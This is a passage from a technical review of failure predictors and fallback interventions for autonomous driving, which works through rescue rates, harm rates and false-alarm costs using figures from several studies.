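A predictor can also forecast a measure of safety instead of the driving model's errors, as Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) do in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*. They point out that a car might mistake a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and still keep a safe distance from it.

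Their main example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera and must stay within five metres of the centre line. The safety measure at time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = |distance from the centre line| − 5 metres

The value *y* is negative while the aircraft is within its limits and zero or positive otherwise. The predictor uses recent values of *y*, recent outputs of the learned component and a description of the conditions, such as the weather, to forecast *y* for the next few seconds.

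The forecast assigns probabilities to a range of possible values, and the alarm depends on the worst of them. Suppose the aircraft is 4.2 metres from the centre line, so *y* is −0.8. The median forecast for two seconds ahead is −0.3, which would be safe, but a conservative predictor still raises the alarm because the forecast gives a 5% chance that *y* will exceed 0.2.

Forecasting *y* accounts for the accumulation of small errors that Ul Haq and colleagues observed. An aircraft that drifts ten centimetres at a time never makes a large error, but *y* rises steadily, so the forecaster can extrapolate the trend. The method also suits a manufacturer who buys the driving model from a supplier, because it doesn't need the model's internal signals or training data.

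Sharifi and colleagues compared four types of forecasting network on the aircraft and on a lane-keeping car, using more than 7,500 GPU hours, and concluded that the approach is effective. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, looking ahead by exactly the minimum time needed to react, was the most accurate network at predicting imminent violations.

The recordings for this method came from closed-loop simulations, since a predictor can't learn to forecast violations from drives in which a human prevents them. SelfOracle and SRP also used failures that a driving model had caused in a simulator. Researchers run the driving model in closed loop once, label the violations that occur, and then score any number of predictors on the recordings. This is probably the best version of the offline method, and the only thing it doesn't measure is the effect of the intervention.

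The method depends on the choice of safety measure. Distance from the centre line works for an empty runway, but a car that stays in its lane can still hit a pedestrian. A car driving in a city would need several measures, including some that depend on what other people do next, and those are harder to forecast.

The moments when a human driver takes back control, as in *BATON*, are another source of labels from real driving. A takeover at least reflects the driver's judgement at the time, but not every takeover prevents a crash. As with Salako and Muhammad's log of interventions, someone has to work out which ones did.

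### Whether a wrong forecast changes the plan

Farid and colleagues assume that a wrong forecast about another car matters if that car gets in the way. In a system with separate modules, engineers can trace how a forecast affects the planned path. A learned driving model may use its internal forecasts differently, or not at all.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on three driving models. One had learned by copying human drivers and another by trial and error in a simulator. The third, SMART, forecasts the movement of several vehicles together. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read from a model's internal signals its prediction of where another vehicle will be in one to four seconds. A second set of probes did the same for the model's own planned position.

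They then altered the internal signals for one other vehicle so that the first probe would show it somewhere else, and checked whether the planned position changed. In some scenes they placed the other vehicle in the car's path to see if the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one.

The plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the first model, 37 of 58 for the second and 40 of 64 for the third, or 62% overall. This is evidence that internal forecasts affect the plan, and that a failure predictor could in principle use errors in them. The plan did not change in the other 38%, and Jeon and colleagues note that it was sometimes good even when the forecast was poor, so an alarm on every wrong forecast would often be unnecessary.

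Only 34 of the 181 scenes involved correcting a mistaken forecast, the case that matters most here. The changes were measured in the second probe's output, and no car drove the new plan, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting forecasts prevents crashes. The probes are also coarse, dividing the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide.

Two other findings count against predictors that rely on internal signals. Before simulated collisions, probes of the model that copies humans showed a clear signal for the vehicle it was about to hit only in the last second, which is too late to stop from 20 metres per second. The model that learned by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but in far fewer collisions. A predictor that makes its own forecast of the traffic might detect the danger sooner, because it wouldn't depend on what the driving model has detected. The late signal may also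 help explain why Advani and colleagues found no measurable advantage in VAD's internal signals, although VAD is a different model.

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random from the simulated scenes. With no other vehicles left, the models went off the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. Irrelevant traffic was evidently helping to keep them on course. A label that counts only errors about vehicles in the way could therefore miss some errors that affect a learned driving model.

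### An experiment on the predictors themselves

A direct test would score many failure predictors offline, measure the safety each one adds in closed-loop control, and calculate the rank correlation between the two. A robot-arm experiment by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues is somewhat similar, and in it favourable offline scores didn't lead to better outcomes. A driving version would need one driving model, perhaps 20 predictors, and several fallback controllers, such as one that brakes hard, one that slows down and follows the lane, and one that simulates a human taking over.

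The researchers would first set every predictor's threshold on separate drives, so that all have the same false-alarm rate per safe trip. Otherwise a predictor could prevent more crashes just by intervening more. They would then calculate several offline scores for each predictor, such as the mean absolute error, the area under the ROC curve, and recall under each of three labels (five-degree, collision and cost-based). Finally, they would measure each predictor's safety gain with each fallback controller in paired runs.

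The correlation estimate becomes more precise with more predictors. If the measured correlation is 0.7, the 95% interval with eight predictors runs from about 0 to 0.94, which is too wide to distinguish almost no correlation from a very strong one. With 20 predictors it runs from about 0.37 to 0.87, and with 40 from about 0.50 to 0.83.

Each safety gain must also be measured over enough scenarios. In the earlier example with 1,000 paired runs, the standard error was about seven crashes. If the true gains of the 20 predictors have a standard deviation of ten crashes, this error would lower a true correlation of 0.85 to a measured one of about 0.70, and the researchers could wrongly blame the offline score for the difference.

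The amount of simulation would be manageable. If each predictor raises an alarm in 200 of 1,000 scenarios, testing 20 predictors with each of three fallback controllers would take 12,000 partial runs, plus the 1,000 runs without a predictor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted their simulated robot arms more than ten times as many times.

Using several fallback controllers would also show whether any single offline score could work. Suppose the ranking of predictors by safety gain with hard braking has a correlation of *ρ* with the ranking for lane following. The highest correlation that one offline score can have with both rankings at once is

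√((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

The limit is 0.97 if *ρ* is 0.9, and a good offline score could then serve for both controllers, but the limit is 0.71 if *ρ* is 0, however carefully someone designs the label. In that second case, a developer would have to choose the fallback controller before the predictor and use an offline score designed for that controller, such as one that counts only alarms early enough for the controller to act.

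## Whether a correct alarm prevents the crash

The car may still crash even when an alarm comes early enough for the fallback controller to act. Among trips that drew an alarm and would have failed without the intervention, the rescue rate is the share that the intervention saved. Among trips that drew an alarm but would have been safe without the intervention, the harm rate is the share that it made unsafe. Both rates depend on the intervention as well as the predictor (the *AutoAgent0* paper compares several responses to the same alarm), and an evaluator has to estimate them from paired runs.

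### From recall to safety gain

Let *p* be the share of trips that would fail without the predictor. The predictor raises an alarm on a share *R* of these trips, which is its recall, and the intervention rescues a share *r* of the trips with an alarm. The other trips would have been safe. The predictor raises a false alarm on a share *f* of them, and the intervention harms a share *h* of those. The safety gain per trip is then

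safety gain = *p* × *R* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*

The first product counts the failures prevented and the second the failures caused. The equation is exact if every trip without an alarm ends as it would have without the predictor, as in exactly reproducible paired runs.

The share of failures prevented is recall times the rescue rate, so a predictor with higher recall can prevent fewer failures. A predictor with a recall of 90% and a rescue rate of 30% prevents 27% of failures, while one with a recall of 50% and a rescue rate of 60% prevents 30%. Their rescue rates can differ even if both use the same brakes, for example because most of the first predictor's alarms come too late.

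All the rates in the equation must be per trip. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per second comes to about 70% per safe twenty-minute trip, so using 0.1% would make the estimate of failures caused by false alarms too low by a factor of 700.

### A correction that switches on only when recovery is possible

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, report enough figures to work through the equation. They leave an existing driving model unchanged and add a second network that can correct its planned path. Their method relies on two sets of situations:

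- The feasible set contains every situation from which the driving model, left alone, would stay safe indefinitely.
- The recoverable set contains the situations from which the driving model would eventually fail, but a correction could first bring the car safely back to the feasible set.

Suppose the driving model hasn't detected a stopped lorry. At 60 metres, the car may be in the recoverable set, because a correction can steer it around the lorry and then return control to the driving model. Stopping behind the lorry would not count as recovery, since the driving model would set off again and hit it. At five metres and normal speed, no correction can prevent the crash.

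One network, *F*, estimates whether the car is in the feasible set. Guan and Li trained it on simulated runs of the driving model, labelling every moment of a safe run 1 and every moment leading up to a failure 0. *F* is therefore a failure predictor whose output falls as the danger grows. Another network, *G*, estimates how quickly a correction could bring the car back. In theory, *G* is *β*ᵏ if recovery takes *k* steps, and 0 if the car fails first. With *β* at 0.99, *G* is 0.82 for recovery in 20 steps and 0.37 for recovery in 100.

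A gate decides whether the correction applies:

output = driving model's output + *g* × correction

Here *g* is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. Each opening is both an alarm and an intervention. The gate opens when *F* is below 0.3 and *G* is at least 0.1, and it stays open until *F* exceeds 0.9. The wide gap between the two *F* thresholds prevents the gate from opening and closing rapidly.

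In one scenario from a real driving log, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters its path from the side. Without corrections, the driving model slows down and the car collides at 14.1 seconds. *F* falls below 0.3 at 9.0 seconds, about five seconds earlier. With corrections, the gate opens three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and the car speeds up and gets past with about half a metre to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed.

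Late braking would probably not have prevented the crash. The driving model braked harder when the other vehicle started moving at 11.3 seconds, and it still crashed.

### The rescue and harm rates

Guan and Li then tested the method in closed loop on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded urban drives. The driving model alone collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The paper doesn't give rescue and harm rates, but they can be calculated from its figures:

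| | Unsafe with the driving model alone | Safe with the driving model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 244 | 1,464 |
| Gate opened at least once | 82.79%, about 202 | 5.81%, about 85 |
| Outcome changed | 117 became safe | 13 became unsafe |
| Calculated rate | rescue rate: 117/202, about 58% | harm rate: 13/85, about 15% |

Putting these into the equation gives

safety gain = 0.143 × 0.828 × 0.579 − 0.857 × 0.058 × 0.153 ≈ 0.061

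or 104 of the 1,708 scenarios. The number of unsafe scenarios falls from 244 to 140, a net reduction of 43%. The paper's headline figure is 48%, which counts the 117 repaired scenarios but not the 13 that became unsafe.

The rough 95% intervals are 51% to 65% for the rescue rate and 9% to 24% for the harm rate. Guan and Li don't say whether the gate always opened before the failure. If it sometimes opened only after a collision, the rescue rate for timely alarms is higher than 58%.

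In theory, the rescue rate should be 100% and the harm rate zero. Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance, such as another driver running a red light, leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. But the proof assumes that the gate uses the exact boundaries of these sets, while the real gate uses the estimates *F* and *G*. It opened in about 85 scenarios that stayed unsafe and in about 85 others that would have been safe anyway.

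A developer can use the same figures to decide what to improve. The gate never opened in about 42 of the unsafe scenarios. Opening it in all of them would have saved about 24 more scenarios at the same rescue rate, whereas making every correction in the unsafe scenarios work would have saved 85 more. Better corrections could therefore save more scenarios than higher recall. Some of the 42 may also have been beyond saving, since the gate is designed to stay closed when *G* indicates that recovery is impossible.

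The net reduction of 43% also depends on the choice of scenarios. One in seven was unsafe, because the test set includes many rare and hazardous situations. Suppose the rates stayed the same but only 1% of scenarios were unsafe. In 10,000 scenarios, the corrections would then prevent about 48 failures and cause about 88. The break-even point is where the two products in the equation are equal:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*f* × *h*) / (*R* × *r*)

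With these figures, *p* is about 1.8%. The rates would probably differ in ordinary driving, which should cause fewer false alarms than a test full of difficult scenes. But the calculation shows why a supplier can't apply a reduction measured on hazardous scenarios to everyday traffic.

### Repairing failures by retraining

Guan and Li compared their method with the more common approach of retraining the whole driving model by reinforcement learning (trial and error) on scenarios where it had failed. Retraining repaired 111 of the 244 unsafe scenarios (45.5%), close to the gated method's 48.0%. But only 871 of the 1,464 previously safe scenarios (59.5%) stayed safe. The other 593 became unsafe, so the total number of unsafe scenarios rose from 244 to 726.

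The retrained model acts in every scenario, so its recall and false-alarm rate are both effectively 100%. Its rescue rate is 45.5% and its harm rate is 40.5%. On a test of only past failures, the two methods would have looked nearly equal.

Such a test can also contain too few safe trips to measure harm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports tests of a simulated car in 54 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. When the car received exact observations from the simulator, it was safe in all 54, so its controllers were adequate. With a learned perception module, it was safe in only nine and hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in the other 45. A program that corrects perception errors during driving prevented the failure in 33 of these 45, and the nine safe scenarios remained safe.

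The paper calls the resulting 73% a recovery rate, but it corresponds to recall multiplied by the rescue rate because it is calculated over all 45 unsafe scenarios. In the 12 that remained unsafe, the car's true state was sometimes outside the range of possible states that the program computed from the perception module's output. If corrections spoiled 28% of safe trips, a test of nine safe trips would still have a 5% chance of showing no harm.

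### When detection falls and success rises

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a predictor at several settings and found that the settings with the highest detection rates had the lowest success rates. In their highway simulation, a car must pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget runs out. They injected faults into the car's high-level commands that could, for example, make it skip a checkpoint.

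Before the car carries out a command, the predictor simulates its effects a few steps ahead. If the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission, the predictor rejects the command and a fallback controller slows the car and follows the lane. Tsai and Hariri varied the number of steps:

| Look-ahead, in steps | Detection | Mission success | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
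| 1 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 5.5 |

A developer who chose the setting with the highest detection rate would get the lowest success rate. Tsai and Hariri explain that predictors with a short look-ahead react too late. These predictors activate the fallback controller about three times as often and still fail more missions.

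The predictor had changed the runs in which the researchers measured detection, so the table doesn't prove that a longer look-ahead makes detection worse. With a look-ahead of eight steps, the predictor may reject a bad command before the car gets into trouble, which leaves fewer problems to detect later. With one step, the car may stay in trouble and keep setting off alarms. To compare detection fairly, the researchers would have to score all five settings on the same runs with the fallback controller disabled.

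It is also unclear what the detection figures measure. The paper calls the table's column "Future detect" and has a "Detection" column in a separate comparison of methods, but it doesn't give a formula for either. The same predictor scores only 0.59 for "Detection", although its mission success of 0.73 and 5.4 fallback activations per run in that comparison closely match the rows for six and eight steps. Mission success doesn't have this ambiguity, and its rise from 0.54 to 0.72 between two and four steps is large for 108 runs per method.

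The comparison of methods gives clearer evidence that detection alone isn't enough. A predictor that checked only the car's current state scored 0.41 on detection, but mission success was 0.44, the same as with no predictor. It activated the fallback controller about 30 times per run, often after the mission was already badly compromised.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed even with the final design. The fallback controller was active in all 30. The predictor detected the problem late or not at all in nine missions, and in time in the other 21. In 24 of the 30, the mission failed on basic driving safety, such as by a collision, which the fallback controller is supposed to prevent. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the 30 failures. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is recovery rather than detection.

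These figures don't show whether the fallback controller ever caused a failure. Mission success rose from 0.44 to 0.73, a net gain of about 31 missions. The intervention could have saved 31 missions and harmed none, or saved 41 and harmed 10. Every method faced the same traffic and faults, so the researchers could have counted the missions saved and the missions harmed. They also tested the predictor without injected faults, and mission success ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 depending on the look-ahead. But they don't report how often the car succeeded with neither injected faults nor the predictor, so the harm rate is unknown.

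### How much warning a car or driver needs

The simplest reason for a failed rescue is too little lead time. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* approaches a stationary obstacle. It keeps its speed during a reaction time *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a*. It covers *vt* metres before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. Dividing the total by *v* gives the lead time it needs:

lead time needed = *t* + *v* / (2*a*)

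At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), with an assumed braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, the second term is 2.3 seconds, which is the warning that automatic brakes with no delay need. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to regain control needs about 5 seconds. The table shows the outcomes for other lead times.

| Lead time | Automatic braking | Driver who reacts after 2.72 seconds |
|---|---|---|
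| 2 s | hits the obstacle at 37 km/h | hits it at 100 km/h |
| 3 s | stops in time | hits it at 94 km/h |
| 5 s | stops in time | hits it at 12 km/h |
| 7 s | stops in time | stops 55 metres short |

The same alarm at three seconds could thus have a rescue rate near 100% with automatic brakes and near zero with a human. Many of the predictors described earlier look only one to three seconds ahead, which is too late for a human to stop the car at this speed. An impact at 12 km/h also lowers the rescue rate as much as one at 100 km/h, so an evaluator should record the impact speed as well.

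The reaction time of 2.72 seconds comes from a review of 100 articles. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the interval from the request until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Across 520 published cases, the study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Four vehicle manufacturers reported a separate set of 1,143 takeovers, with a mean of 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that times from driving simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars.

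The average takeover time is a poor basis for choosing a lead time, because some drivers take much longer than most. With seven seconds of warning, a driver in the example above can stop only by taking over in less than about 4.7 seconds. If one driver in ten needs longer than that, the rescue rate by braking can't exceed 90%, even though the average driver has plenty of time.

A driver may also be able to steer around the obstacle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested this with 57 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the participants did a memory task. It signalled them to take over seven seconds before it would have reached a crash site. Each participant did this nine times, in different combinations of traffic and task difficulty, and nobody crashed.

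The rescue rate was therefore 100%, but the conditions were favourable. The participants had practised, and they knew that a request would come and what to do when it did. The request came within a minute of the start of automated driving. Someone who has been reading for two hours on a motorway might respond differently.

The researchers also looked at the time left after the driver had regained control. Driving was best, and drivers felt safest, when five or six seconds remained. The total warning time that drivers preferred followed a simple pattern:

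preferred warning = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

For a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, this comes to about 8.5 seconds, or 236 metres at 100 km/h. Seven seconds had been enough for safety, so the extra time reflects a preference for comfort. Much earlier warnings can backfire, because drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

### Keeping a fallback available

A fixed lead time does not account for the car's surroundings. Two seconds may be enough on an empty road but not when another car blocks the only way out. Engineers can instead calculate the states from which a collision is unavoidable and have the system intervene before the car reaches them.

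Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, tested safety controllers with two cars at a junction and a roundabout. One version of the controller assumed that the other car might do anything physically possible. The second used a forecast, such as a left turn, to narrow the possibilities. Without a safety controller, the cars came within a metre of each other in 55 cases. The first version reduced this to two and the second to four. The test was easy because the controlled car aimed for only 2 metres per second and the forecasts were always correct.

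An intervention can solve one problem and create another. In one series of runs, the safety controller steered the car away from oncoming traffic and towards the kerb. A second controller, meant to avoid the kerb, then pushed the car further along until it could no longer return to its planned route. The car ended up as much as 16.7 metres off course.

An evaluator can test a fallback controller separately from the predictor by starting it from many states. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a fallback controller that worked from images maintained safety from 240 of 250 states, compared with 246 for one that knew the true state. Such a test gives a rescue rate only if the starting states resemble those where the predictor would raise an alarm.

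Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, go further and change how the vehicle moves before any alarm, so that it always has a fallback. Their planner works out several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each time, it makes two plans:

1. The normal plan pursues the vehicle's goal and may rely on the learned vision system.
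2. The fallback plan leads to a state in which the vehicle can stay safe without vision, such as a drone on the ground or an aircraft at a standstill.

Both plans must begin with the same step. If the vision system fails after that step, the vehicle is still on the path of a fallback plan that the planner has already checked.

In one simulation, a drone has to cross a busy road and can't land on it. With this method, the drone slows down on the near side, where it can still land, and crosses only once the planner has found a fallback plan that reaches the far side. A simpler planner is also alerted when the vision system fails, but it starts looking for a fallback only then, and its drone crash-lands on the road. The drone using this method had a perfect failure predictor, so the simulation tested only the planning.

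Sinha and colleagues tested the method with an imperfect predictor on a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. When the alarm went off, the aircraft braked to a stop as a fallback. They set the alarm threshold using 100 runs and tested it on 900 others, in which the weather could worsen at any time. They allowed for a failure risk of up to 10%, but the aircraft never left the runway. They also simulated the runs without the fallback and found that over 80% of the stopped aircraft would have left the runway.

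All of those aircraft were rescued, and none of the unnecessary stops led to a runway departure. The result depends on having a fallback that is easy to define. An aircraft alone on a runway can stop safely, but a car in traffic often can't. The guarantee also weakens if conditions differ from those used to set the threshold, and the system can't return to normal operation after an alarm.

Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, look for another path only after a problem has arisen. Their network, SPARQ, evaluates whether a planned path is safe when the perception system has missed another road user. A separate monitor must supply that road user's approximate location. If the path is unsafe, SPARQ selects a replacement from a set of alternatives. It can evaluate about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds,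 so computation uses very little of the lead time.

The researchers tested SPARQ on recorded scenes from which they had removed a road user. It identified 92% of the most dangerous plans, and 72% of its alarms for such plans were correct. A more cautious method, which considered everywhere the missed road user could go, identified 99%, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. It often rejected every available path, which left stopping as the only option.

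The SPARQ paper shows only two examples of its replacement paths. In one, the car changes lane to avoid a vehicle it had missed. In the other, it has no safe option on the road, so it leaves the road to get past. Two examples aren't enough to estimate how often the replacement paths prevent a crash. The 92% recall can't be used as that estimate either, because the same network both raises the alarm and approves the replacement.

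As an invented example, suppose that 250 of 256 possible paths are dangerous and six are safe. If SPARQ misses 8% of the dangerous paths, it approves 20 of them along with the six safe ones. A car that picked one of these 26 paths at random would choose a dangerous one about three times in four. This error becomes more likely as the number of safe paths falls, so the rescue rate could be lowest in the scenes where the car most needs a replacement. A closed-loop test in which the car drives the chosen paths would show how often it chooses a dangerous one.

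## What unnecessary interventions cost

A failure predictor that makes four decisions a second makes 14,400 an hour. If it raises a false alarm on one decision in a thousand, and the false alarms occur independently, it raises about 14 an hour. If the driving model fails once in 100 hours, that comes to 1,440 false alarms per failure. For comparison, the *BATON* benchmark allowed one false alarm an hour.

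### Alarms that come in clusters

False alarms tend to come in runs, because camera images a quarter of a second apart look nearly the same. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next decision. A run then lasts ten decisions on average, or 2.5 seconds, and the 14 alarms an hour form about 1.4 separate episodes. A passenger would notice the episodes, so an evaluator should count them instead of individual alarms.

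Many systems also have a persistence rule, under which the car intervenes only after, say, three alarms in a row. A developer who assumes that false alarms are independent would expect this rule to reduce them to one in about 70,000 hours. But 81% of the clustered runs above last for at least three decisions, so the rule removes only 19% of the episodes.

The rule also delays correct alarms. At four decisions a second, the third alarm comes half a second after the first, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels ten metres in that time. Some failures never produce three alarms in a row. Suppose the predictor makes eight decisions in the two seconds before a failure and has a 50% chance of raising an alarm at each, independently. It raises at least one alarm before 99.6% of failures but three in a row before only 42%. The rule misses fewer failures if correct alarms cluster too.

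In a simulation described in *AutoAgent0*, a monitor measured the driving model's uncertainty and could brake only after three consecutive high readings. The uncertainty did not stay high for three readings, and the car hit a pedestrian in the lane ahead.

### Fewer collisions and fewer completed routes

The *AutoAgent0* experiments use *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark that penalises needless caution as well as collisions. It consists of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same roads and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version of it. For example, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or lorries block both lanes and the car has to wait. There are 17 types of alteration, and in some the car should drive on, because the traffic cone is in the next lane or the pedestrians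 are standing safely on the pavement. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes.

The *AutoAgent0* researchers took a driving model called SparseDriveV2, left it unchanged, and added protection in three stages:

1. Fixed rules check each planned path for collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress and lane keeping. If no path passes, the car brakes.
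2. The rules get better information about the scene. The system compares camera and lidar data, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can inspect doubtful objects.
3. Instead of only braking, the car can try recovery manoeuvres such as reversing or driving around an obstacle.

A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without a collision or another serious infraction, so a car that stands still until the 180-second limit fails.

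| Version | Success | Collisions per route | Routes that failed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | unknown |
| With rule-based checks | 60.0% | 0.095 | at least 30.5% |
| With better scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 | at least 21.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 | at least 2.1% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With rule-based checks, 40% of routes failed and at most 9.5% had a collision, so at least 30.5% failed in some other way. On most of those routes, the car probably stopped and never moved again.

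Over 200 routes, the rule-based checks prevented about 70 collisions. But the car completed seven fewer routes, so it must have failed on at least seven that the driving model had completed alone. The figures don't show how many stops were unnecessary. On some routes, the car may have braked for a real obstacle and then had no way past it.

Better scene information both raised the success rate and reduced collisions. It revealed road users the system had missed and removed false detections. Changing the threshold alone usually can't do both, because it trades one kind of error for the other.

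The recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate again. Compared with braking, the car completed about 19 more routes but also had about 19 more collisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a collision is than an unfinished route, which the success rate doesn't reflect because it counts both as failures.

On the altered routes that call for no special response, the full system succeeded as often as the driving model alone. This is reassuring, although the rates would also match if the full system had fixed some of the driving model's failures and introduced an equal number of new ones.

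### Monitors that stop the car too often

The researchers also compared the full system with six other ways of protecting the same driving model, most adapted from earlier research. They ran this comparison on 160 of the routes, half standard and half altered.

| Added protection | Driving score | Success, standard routes | Success, altered routes | Success, all routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 63.8% |
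| Safe-distance rules that request braking | 69.5 | 66.2% | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Planner that adjusts speed | 67.7 | 55.0% | 42.5% | 48.8% |
| Planner that adjusts speed and steering | 62.7 | 65.0% | 47.5% | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 60.0% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Language model that can choose a stopping area | 51.0 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| Language model that can choose a recovery manoeuvre | 62.6 | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.3% |
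| Full system | 80.7 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |

All six alternatives lowered the overall success rate. The uncertainty monitor did worst, reducing the number of successful routes from 102 to 74. It must have caused failures on at least 28 routes, more than a quarter of those the driving model completed on its own.

The driving score alone does not show this, because the uncertainty monitor raised the score from 66.7 to 67.6. Running out of time only multiplies the score by 0.7, so a car that covers 90% of its route and then stands still until the time limit still scores 63 out of 100.

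The car completed the fewest routes with the monitor that failed to brake for the pedestrian, and the monitor's design may explain why. It measures how evenly the driving model rates its best candidate paths, slows the car when the ratings are too close, and stops it if the warning continues. The driving model regains control only after five low readings in a row. If the car stops in front of something unfamiliar, its view stays the same, so the uncertainty may stay high and keep it there.

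The language model with recovery manoeuvres completed six more altered routes than the driving model alone, but ten fewer standard ones. On these figures, it would complete more routes overall only if more than about 62% of them were unusual. A car in everyday traffic meets unusual situations far less often than that.

The researchers ran each method only once per route, and a repeat could turn out differently. Chance could explain a fall of four routes, as with the language model and recovery manoeuvres, but not a fall of 28. The researchers also built and tuned the competing methods themselves, and the original versions might do better in the settings they were designed for.

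### A gentler response makes false alarms cheaper

How much a false alarm worsens driving depends on what the car does next. *AutoAgent0* kept the checks the same and varied only the car's response when no path passed them.

| Response | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random recovery manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Manoeuvre chosen by a vision-language model | 77.0% | 0.125 |
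| The same, with speed and distances adjusted | 77.3% | 0.200 |
| The same, with up to three attempts | 77.3% | 0.125 |
| The same, with reasons for earlier rejections | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Every response that involved a manoeuvre led to more collisions than braking. Random manoeuvres caused four times as many and completed slightly fewer routes, so giving the car more options is not enough. The largest gain in success came from giving the vision-language model the reasons the checks had rejected its last suggestion. The simulation also paused while the model made its choice, typically for about four seconds, whereas real traffic would keep moving.

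Interventions also make the ride less comfortable. On a second benchmark with 280 photorealistic scenarios, the full system raised the success rate of SparseDriveV2 from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the share of driving that stayed within limits for acceleration, jerk and turning fell from 93.4% to 76.0%.

An older system, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), had a milder response. It used rules to check each path from a learned planner for physical feasibility, compliance with traffic law and collisions. If a path failed, the system generated alternatives that kept the car's speed, kept its distance from other vehicles or stopped it, and used the acceptable one closest to the original path. A needless intervention might therefore change the car's path by only a few centimetres.

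In closed-loop simulation based on recorded city drives, interventions reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Hard braking also fell, from 312.8 to 24.2 events per 1,000 miles, so interventions don't have to make a ride rougher. But passive driving increased from 213.9 to 277.0 events per 1,000 miles. Vitelli and colleagues counted an event as passive when the car was more than 5 metres per second slower than the human in the recording and had fallen behind. They considered the increase necessary to reduce collisions.

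They then drove the system for more than 150 miles in San Francisco, where the rules were in control for 7.9% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much of that time was necessary. At the simulated rate, the learned planner alone would have had about 14 collisions in 150 miles. If the car averaged 15 miles per hour, the rules were in control for about 47 minutes, which suggests that for much of that time they were preventing something less serious than a collision.

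### Drivers who stop responding

If the intervention is a warning to a human driver, a false alarm may have little immediate effect. In *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (2024), a simulator study, more than two-thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator after a false warning, but only 6.2% braked. At 14 false warnings an hour, a driver would still brake needlessly about once an hour, at least until they began to ignore the warnings.

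The greater harm of a false warning is that drivers respond more slowly to the next real one. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in a driving simulator (*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*). Each received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the emergency vehicle by an average of 8.45 seconds at the next alert, which was real, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was real. By the third alert, when everyone had experienced one false and one real alert, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

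False alarms can also cancel the benefit of a warning. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to report hazards as quickly as possible. When every video contained a hazard, warning beeps made responses faster, even if the beep came slightly late. In a second experiment, half of the videos had no hazard and some of the beeps were false. Drivers found hazards no faster than without beeps, even in the group for which 80% of the beeps were correct. The hazards were fairly easy to find, though, and Song and Wolfe note that distracted drivers might have benefited more.

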